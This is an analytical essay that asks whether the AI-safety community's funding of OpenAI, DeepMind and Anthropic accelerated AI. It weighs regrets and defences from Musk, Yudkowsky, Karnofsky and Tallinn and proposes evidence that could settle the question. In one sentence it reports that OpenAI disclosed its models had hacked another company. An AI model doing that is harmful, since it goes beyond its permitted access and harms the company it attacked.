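Musk's best-known statement dates from July 2026, when he told The Economist that his attempt to counter Google by helping to create OpenAI had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention". The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass human intelligence in 5 years* has the fullest wording. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* adds that he gave Anthropic's split from OpenAI as an example of those effects. It also says he had hoped to slow the race,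 but in the quoted words he says only that he had not meant to speed AI up.

Musk admitted to the speed-up but did not say it was bad. According to CursDeGuvernare's *Elon Musk, interviu*, he still put the chance that killer robots destroy humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, but thought people should probably not press a stop button even if one existed, because abundance was the most likely result. MyJoyOnline reports that The Economist recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, so he might have sounded less relaxed a few days later.

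Musk's earlier complaints were about other things. In February 2023 he objected that OpenAI had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company" under Microsoft's control (Fortune, 2023). In May he called himself a "huge idiot" for leaving before it took off (Fortune, 2023), and by July he had launched xAI. His regret at missing OpenAI's success suggests he did not wish the lab had never existed.

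Yudkowsky regrets what other people did. Big Think quotes him telling the podcaster Ezra Klein in 2025 that on the day OpenAI launched he realised that humanity "probably wasn't going to survive this". A longer passage on Quotewise, a quotation site that gives no date or source for it, explains why. OpenAI came out of a conference about the looming risk of an AI disaster, and he considered it about the worst possible response. In his view, the founders wanted to share the research with everyone because they feared that a secretive elite would control AI, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it.

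Counting Musk and Yudkowsky together as supporters who regret OpenAI combines two opposite criticisms, because Musk is sorry that it stopped being open and Yudkowsky is appalled that it set out to be open.

Neither passage from Yudkowsky mentions DeepMind, though DT Next repeats that he introduced its founders to Thiel in 2010. One participant in an online discussion claimed Yudkowsky had admitted that his efforts mainly drew people into AI, helped bring DeepMind and OpenAI into existence and made the situation worse. Another vaguely remembered similar remarks but could recall only a tweet blaming Musk for ending a period when everyone got along. Unless someone produces the original statement, the admission remains a rumour.

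In a post of 3 February 2023, reprinted in Smoking Robot, Altman credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone to accelerate AGI. People also quote this as an admission by the community, but Altman was talking about somebody else and did not treat acceleration as a fault. DT Next reports that he has also suggested Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. If he meant that, he thought speeding up AI was a service to the world, but he may have been teasing, perhaps about the credit as well.

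### Statements of defence

Karnofsky defended the OpenAI grant in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published in January 2023. He accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, other things being equal, but did not think this was the only consideration. He said OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents, and that whether it was a negative force was "highly debatable". He also judged the grant separately from the company, because much of the grant's purpose was to give the foundation a part in OpenAI's early decisions.

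That separation is fair, but he gave no example of a decision that had changed. His overall verdict is also ambiguous enough for both critics and defenders to quote. In the transcript, he says he does not look back on the grant as "one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones". He may have meant that it was among the better ones, with a stray "don't" in the transcript, or that it was middling.

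Moskovitz, who paid for the grant, defended it more narrowly, saying he hoped the foundation's involvement had slowed AI down, but he did not estimate its effect. By the time Anthropic listed its shares in 2026, he was worried that AI was moving too fast for society to control. That worry is about the outcome and is consistent with his defence of the grant.

In 2025 Tallinn defended his decision to invest in Anthropic. He had hesitated at the time, but when he imagined a world in which he had declined, he did not see it as "obviously better". He added that the difference might still become apparent. This is consistent with "Plan A failed", because an investment can fail to buy influence without doing any damage. But "obviously" is a demanding standard. A world without his investment could be one or two percentage points safer, which would matter enormously without being obvious. His imagined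 world also depends on his belief that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic anyway, and Newcomer's reporting gives good reason to doubt that belief.

There is also a second-hand defence of OpenAI's board seat. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum remembered Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, saying that the grant had led to positive changes she couldn't describe because of confidentiality agreements, and that she did not think it a bad decision in retrospect. Even if the memory is accurate, outsiders learn only that an informed person at the foundation approved of its grant, and the same agreements would have hidden any failures.

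### What each witness could know

Each of these people knew something that outsiders did not, but usually not what would have happened without the support.

| Speaker | What the speaker was well placed to know | What the speaker had at stake | What the statement leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, 2023 to 2026 | How much say his shares gave him | Anthropic shares, and his standing as a campaigner for a pause | Who would have bought the shares instead |
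| Musk, 2026 | Why he backed OpenAI | A competing lab, and a planned appeal against OpenAI | How fast Google would have moved alone |
| Yudkowsky, 2025 | What he thought when OpenAI launched | A reputation built on warning about AI | Whether OpenAI's founders would have acted without the community |
| Altman, 2023 | What drew him to AGI | OpenAI's standing against a prominent critic | Whether he would have started a lab without reading Yudkowsky |
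| Karnofsky, 2023 | What the OpenAI board discussed from 2017 to 2021 | His own grant, and a financial interest in OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife | What another director would have done |
| Moskovitz | What Altman and the foundation wrote in 2016 | His own grant, and Anthropic shares | What OpenAI would have done with $30 million less |
| Cotra, second-hand | What her colleagues thought the board seat had achieved | Her employer's reputation | Which changes she meant |

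Musk had little to lose by admitting that his own project had backfired. The News International reports that a federal jury had found in May 2026 that his $150 billion claim against OpenAI and others came too late, and that he intended to appeal. It suited him to present OpenAI as a charitable project that had gone wrong. He also said that "all roads lead to acceleration", which excuses xAI. If that is true, his decision to back OpenAI mattered less than his talk of knock-on effects implies.

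Karnofsky has disclosed a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife, who worked at OpenAI before she became president of Anthropic. Praise for OpenAI could therefore benefit his family financially, as well as serve his pride in his own grant.

Tallinn made the clearest statement against his own interest while explaining to Hsu why lab leaders who admit the danger keep racing. He said Hassabis had planned for DeepMind to build a comfortable lead, stop at some point, and use the lead to make AI safer, but that this became impossible once OpenAI, then Anthropic and xAI, existed. Tallinn has known Hassabis since about 2011 and sat on DeepMind's board, so he had good reason to know the plan. He named Anthropic as one of the companies that spoiled it, although he owns part of Anthropic, and he did so in passing, without trying to excuse or accuse himself.

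This supports the critics' claim that the labs the community backed undermined one another. It is much weaker evidence about Anthropic alone, because OpenAI had already ended DeepMind's chance of an unchallenged lead, and Tallinn never put money into OpenAI. The plan also required Google to let DeepMind stop, and it is hard to imagine a company competing for customers doing that.

Neither his 2025 defence nor his interview with Hsu addresses the most specific evidence against his investment, the account that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot led OpenAI to rush out ChatGPT.

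### Why regret is weak evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far a statement should change an assessor's mind:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the support raised the risk ÷ chance of the statement if the support lowered it)*

A supporter's regret is weak evidence that the support raised the risk, because AI now looks frightening and many supporters would express regret whatever their support had done. As an invented example, 60 per cent of supporters might express regret if their support had raised the risk, and 50 per cent if it had lowered it. An assessor who started with even odds should then respond to one such statement by raising the probability that the support raised the risk from 50 to about 55 per cent. The ratio of the two percentages will be close to one whenever people are reacting to a situation that would look much the same either way.

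Tallinn would probably have been almost as alarmed in April 2023 if he had never invested in anything. ChatGPT and GPT-4, the models that set off the race, came from OpenAI, which he had not funded.

A statement is stronger evidence if the speaker would be unlikely to make it unless it were true. Suppose Tallinn said that venture firms had refused Anthropic, that the founders had told him they could not start without his money, and that he now wished he had declined. This would damage his reputation, and it would include facts he was in a position to know about what would have happened without his money. If supporters would say such a thing 20 per cent of the time when the support had raised the risk and 2 per cent of the time when it had lowered it, the probability that it raised the risk would go from 50 to 91 per cent. Tallinn has said nearly the opposite about the venture firms, so "Plan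 A failed" does not count as a confession of this kind.

The same test applies to defences. If 95 per cent of donors would defend a grant that had lowered the risk and 80 per cent would defend one that had raised it, a donor's defence reduces the estimated probability that the grant raised the risk only from 50 to 46 per cent. A defence would be stronger evidence if it came from someone with a reason to attack, for example if Yudkowsky said that founding Anthropic had made the world safer.

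Musk's praise for Amodei comes a little closer to that. He called Amodei, who heads a competing lab, very principled, and thought everyone he had met at Anthropic meant well. But he used the compliment to attack Altman, saying Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they did not trust Altman. He also warned that good intentions were not enough to remove the danger.

A change of mind deserves less weight when it follows the speaker's interest. Achiam (2023), an OpenAI employee, defended Altman's record on safety on 24 November 2023, days after Altman's return as chief executive. He called the record far from perfect but much better than most alternatives. He wrote that in 2019 he had been a strong "No" in any discussion of selling AI, because he feared what the incentives would do to the company. By 2023 OpenAI was selling AI, and he stood to gain.

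Achiam handled his conflict of interest about as well as a witness can. He disclosed his financial stake in the second message of the thread and promised to rely mainly on things outsiders could observe, which readers can check without trusting him. But his change of mind adds little evidence, because years of working at a company and owning part of it could have changed his mind even if his first view was correct.

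The heads of labs have something to gain from warning about AI. Tallinn told Hsu he is sure that many of them believe in the danger, but that admitting it also makes them more legitimate to their staff, because talented researchers know that AI could get out of hand and do not want to work for somebody who dismisses the possibility. He thought the billions that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had paid to attract researchers were some evidence that dismissing the danger makes hiring more expensive. If he is right, a supporter cannot treat a chief executive's warning as proof that the community's influence survived inside a lab.

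Giving something up is better evidence of sincerity than any statement. Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's agreement even though he believed this would cost him most of his family's wealth, and Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested. Their sacrifices show that they meant what they said about the labs, but neither man was in a position to know whether the labs would have existed without the community.

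Tallinn, by contrast, expressed regret but in 2025 was still following his policy of investing in AI to pay for safety work, though he was open to improving it. Regretting an early bet on AI has also become respectable among people who worry about catastrophic risk, so expressing that regret may now do a donor's reputation more good than harm.

### Shared sources and silence

Agreement among several supporters is stronger evidence if they reached their views separately. With the invented figures for regret, five independent statements would raise the probability of harm from 50 to 71 per cent. If all five people got their view from one conversation, it would rise only to about 55 per cent.

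The three defences of the OpenAI grant are not independent of one another. Moskovitz settled on his account after talking to Karnofsky, and Cotra worked at the foundation that Karnofsky had run. Moskovitz also reread the messages from 2016, which makes his account the best grounded of the three, but outsiders have not seen those messages. Together, the three statements are little more evidence than one would be. Tallinn came to AI risk through Yudkowsky's essays and talked to him before investing in Anthropic, so their pessimism is not independent either.

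Most of the people who gave support have said little in public about whether they were right to. The Center for Emerging Risk Research invested in both of Anthropic's early rounds but has been far less visible in this debate than Tallinn. Many engineers joined a lab because people in the community recommended it, and only a few have published their reasons for staying or leaving. Until May 2024, former OpenAI staff who had signed its non-disparagement agreement could not criticise the company, so any collection of their earlier remarks will look too favourable.

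Supporters who stay silent may be content, embarrassed, legally bound or afraid of losing their jobs. An assessor who reads their silence as approval or guilt will conclude that the support did well or badly without having learned anything about the labs. The supporters who do speak are also unusual. Tallinn and Moskovitz answer critics in online forums, which few large investors do, and their candour has made them easier to blame than investors who never explained themselves.

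## Evidence that could settle the question

Supporters' recollections are weak evidence, partly because everyone now knows how ChatGPT turned out. Emails and budgets from 2017 are better evidence because they predate it. An assessor should also decide which findings would count against each claim before looking at the evidence, because people can make almost any finding fit their view afterwards.

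| Claim | Evidence to look for | Would support it | Would count against it | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2017 grant did not speed OpenAI up | OpenAI's accounts and research plans, 2017–2019 | Other donors ready to pay, or no project waiting for money | Experiments that OpenAI cut or delayed for lack of money | Probably; only fragments are public |
| The board seat made OpenAI safer | Open Philanthropy's review; board minutes | Dated decisions that changed because Karnofsky objected | Four years without one | Minutes probably; the review may not |
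| Venture firms would have funded Anthropic in 2021 | Written offers and refusals | An offer of about $100 million on terms the founders could accept | Refusals that cite its structure or safety aims | Probably; only recollections are public |
| Others would soon have built GPT-3 and ChatGPT | Rivals' budgets from before each release | Approved plans for something similar | No such plans until after the release | Partly public |
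| The community's approval brought Anthropic its early staff | A survey, checked against old messages | Many who would otherwise have gone elsewhere | Nearly all would have joined anyway | Nobody seems to have done it |
| Safety-minded labs keep costly promises | Their conduct after Anthropic's listing | A rule that survives while a rival gains from its absence | A rule that goes once it costs money | Accumulating now |
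| Ties do not silence evaluators | Drafts set beside published reports | Damaging findings that reach the public intact | Findings that soften or vanish | Reports are public; most drafts are not |

### The missing grant review

Open Philanthropy planned to review its OpenAI grant informally every year and more deeply when the three-year term ended in 2020. It meant to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed OpenAI's activities or Open Philanthropy's own thinking. An Effective Altruism Forum user later searched for the deeper review and could not find it. The foundation may never have written it, because the review was meant for deciding whether to renew the grant, and the foundation's database shows no later grant to OpenAI.

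One user guessed that the foundation made no second grant to OpenAI because it had not found OpenAI to be a positive force. Another pointed out that OpenAI had created its for-profit company in 2019 and so had better sources of money. Either explanation fits, so the lack of a second grant is poor evidence of how well the first one worked.

A review from 2020 would be valuable because its writers could not have known about ChatGPT or Anthropic. The useful part would be examples, such as a release that OpenAI delayed at Karnofsky's urging. The overall verdict would deserve less weight because Karnofsky would have been judging his own work on the board of a lab that employed his wife and her brother.

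Karnofsky's 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, is the nearest published substitute for a review of the grant. He disagreed that the grant had done net harm, then added "but I don't know". He also said his job was to find ten things to do and have nine of them "fail embarrassingly", in the hope that the tenth would make up for the rest. By that standard an unfavourable review would be an ordinary result, and the foundation would lose little by publishing it. Confidentiality is a better reason not to publish, but the foundation could ask OpenAI for permission or publish its conclusions without the details.

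### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

The jury in Musk's suit against OpenAI found only that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted that finding. The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its donors, so the verdict doesn't settle any of the claims in the table. The documents from the case are more useful, and according to KTVU's *Live updates*, they include text messages, emails and Brockman's private journal.

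Brockman's notes of 6 November 2017, which OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reprints at length, are some of the best evidence on whether donations sped OpenAI up. He wrote that the lab needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". This supports Moskovitz's doubt that the grant sped OpenAI up. But Brockman was drafting what to tell Musk, whose money was in doubt, so he had reason to make OpenAI sound able to manage without Musk. OpenAI's accounts would show whether its fundraising shortfall in 2018 stopped any work.

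The notes count against another part of Moskovitz's defence, the idea that OpenAI could have drawn on its founding donors' pledges. Brockman recorded Musk complaining that he had supplied 70 per cent of the cash while other people named on the website had not contributed. If Musk had paid about $38 million by then, his percentage implies that everyone else had paid about $16 million, and Open Philanthropy's first instalment could have been $10 million of that. His percentage may be too high, because he wanted to show how much OpenAI needed him, but bank records would show the true share.

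The case also revealed an alternative that Moskovitz did not mention in his forum replies. Bloomberg Government reports that in 2017 the founders considered a for-profit company in which Musk would hold a majority and appoint four of the 12 directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would each have one seat. According to OpenAI, the talks failed that September because it refused him full control, and he then proposed merging the lab into Tesla. With $10 million less, the founders might have accepted one of his offers instead of going to investors sooner. xAI's F grade from the Future of Life Institute suggests that an OpenAI under Musk might have been less careful, though it might also have been slower.

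Musk's lawyers quoted a few lines of the journal, and OpenAI answered with longer passages that still leave out part of the entry. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers also used testimony from Toner, Sutskever and Mira Murati, all formerly of OpenAI, to attack Altman's credibility. Answers to questions chosen for that purpose may reveal little about what Karnofsky's seat changed.

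Old emails can still be used to check what people now claim. Musk says he would have created a non-profit, open-source foundation with or without Altman. In an email of 20 November 2015 that OpenAI published, he wrote that the non-profit structure did not seem optimal and that a standard corporation was probably better. He might well have started a lab without Altman, but it seems less likely that it would have been purely a charity.

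### Offers from other investors

Tallinn's claim that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic anyway should be one of the easiest to check, because investors and founders usually keep their correspondence. Midha says that 21 of 22 firms refused, but Tallinn could still be right if the remaining firm had offered the whole sum. The emails would show how much that firm offered, on what terms, and whether the others refused before or after the first round closed in May 2021.

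Anthropic's prospectus is less help, because it describes the shares the company has sold and not the offers it never received. According to thezvi's close reading of the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026. The $704 million from the first two rounds is 0.5 per cent of that. This small share doesn't show that the early backers were dispensable, because they invested when few others would.

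OpenAI's search for computing power left some record of competing offers. Microsoft beat Amazon to the first deal with the lab, as techyes (2026) recounts from the trial documents, so OpenAI could probably have found another supplier. This is much weaker evidence that OpenAI could have replaced Open Philanthropy, which offered unrestricted cash and wanted a say over safety in return.

How much credit the investors deserve for Anthropic's character depends partly on what its founders already believed. Shultz's hostile essay *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026) relays a New York Times investigation that traced Dario Amodei's involvement in effective altruism back to 2008. Other co-founders reportedly showed a strong interest in it when they shared a house in San Francisco. If they held these views long before anyone invested, Anthropic might have cared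 about safety whoever funded it. The evidence also strengthens the case for counting the founders as members of the safety community.

### Labs that did without the support

Labs that former OpenAI staff founded with ordinary venture money, such as Safe Superintelligence, show roughly what Anthropic might have been without the community's money. An assessor could record how soon each lab came near the frontier, what safety rules it published and whether it followed them. The community's money was probably replaceable if these labs did about as well as Anthropic on safety, but not if their investors pushed safety work aside.

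The market changed after ChatGPT, which biases this comparison. Village Global's *Henry Shi on Joining Anthropic* describes former OpenAI researchers who already have five written offers from investors, and those investors may be eager partly because Anthropic succeeded. Companies founded before ChatGPT's release are a fairer comparison. The assessor should list them by founding date and include those that closed, because a list of survivors would make funding look easier to find than it was.

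xAI is another candidate. But Altman testified that Musk had tried to poach OpenAI's staff, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), so xAI's speed may owe something to people whom OpenAI had trained.

To measure acceleration, an assessor can time how long Chinese developers, and others who let anyone download their models, take to match each new model from a lab the community supported. The seven months DeepMind took to match GPT-3 does not work for this, because DeepMind also had the community's help.

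The delay is probably a minimum estimate of how much earlier the leader's model came than a follower's would have without it, since the followers could copy its results. Some also train directly on another model's answers (distillation). A follower that took six months with this help might have taken seven months without it, or three years. It might even have taken less than six months, if having nobody ahead would have made it hurry more. Budgets the follower approved before the leader's release would narrow the range.

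### Asking the early staff

Anthropic had about 40 staff when it announced its second funding round, few enough for a researcher to interview all of them about why they joined. The researcher could ask which other jobs they could have taken, whom they consulted and what advice they got, and check the answers against messages from the time. This would be better than asking whether they would have joined without the community's approval, because they never faced that choice and could only guess.

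Refusals to answer would make the result less precise. If 30 of the 40 reply and 12 say that the community's approval was decisive, the true share is between 30 per cent (if it was decisive for none of the other ten) and 55 per cent (if it was decisive for all of them). Either figure would support Remmelt Ellen's claim that Anthropic could have lost a large part of its base if the community had refused to support it. An upper limit below 10 per cent would count against his claim.

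The same questions would help with the argument between Greenblatt and NickLaing over the OpenAI grant, which depended on how many people Open Philanthropy's apparent endorsement had attracted. People who joined OpenAI after March 2017 could say whether they had heard of the grant.

### After the listing

Anthropic's conduct as a public company will test whether the community's influence survives commercial pressure. The founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the ordinary votes, according to thezvi. Public shareholders will have no voice in running the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), so the founders cannot blame a shareholder vote if Anthropic breaks a promise. They will still face pressure from rivals and from roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power.

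A trust that elects most of the directors is meant to protect the company's purpose, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. If the trust openly opposed a dangerous launch and stopped it, supporters could point to a safeguard that worked. If the founders and employees overruled the trust, critics would have the clearest evidence yet that good intentions at the start had not been enough.

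thezvi thinks Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI systems can help build their successors. If Anthropic did slow down alone and lost customers, that would be strong evidence for the supporters because it would be so surprising. We would learn little if it failed to slow down, since that is what we already expect.

Anthropic has also warned investors that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Outsiders can compare each model's launch date with the date when the company or its evaluators finished testing it.

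Spending on safety is harder to track. The draft prospectus gave no figure for it, but Anthropic has said that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. A single week chosen by the company is a weak baseline. The figure could become useful if the embedded evaluators measured it every quarter under a fixed definition. Without a fixed definition, a company can raise the figure by relabelling ordinary product work as safety.

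A fall after the listing would not prove that selling shares caused it, since rivals might be cutting back too. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026, so an assessor could compare changes at the two companies over the same period. But a company that has made few promises can look consistent while doing very little.

Evaluators will also face harder choices now that a damaging report could move a share price. If METR published in full a finding that delayed a launch, that would be strong evidence against the charge that its ties stop it from reporting problems. The News International reports that Musk has suggested giving leading labs one or two weeks to test each other's models before release. Rivals have good reason to look for faults, so a serious flaw that a rival found and METR had omitted would be worth investigating. A third party would have to reproduce the flaw, because rivals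 also have reason to exaggerate.

### What can be answered, and when

OpenAI's accounts, Anthropic's early offers and the survey of staff could show whether particular donors and investors were replaceable, and roughly what share of the labs' early staff the community supplied. Researchers could learn this now if the people who hold the information agreed to share it.

The OpenAI board's record may not become available until confidentiality matters less to the people involved, and some of it was probably never written down. If Karnofsky persuaded Altman of something in a private conversation, only the two of them may know.

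Later evidence could also show how much the preparation time lost through this support mattered. Once very powerful systems exist, researchers could record when people discovered each method that keeps them safe. The lost time mattered more if many of those methods came from work done around 2020 than if nearly all came from the year before the systems were built.

No archive will show what the world would have been like without the three labs. Old budgets can show how much Google planned to spend on chatbots in 2021, but not what it would have done in 2025 if nobody had forced it to act.

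Whether a catastrophe eventually happens will not settle the question either. If people agree on today's chance of catastrophe and disagree only about what it would have been without the support, neither a disaster nor a safe outcome should change their minds about whether the support raised or lowered the risk.
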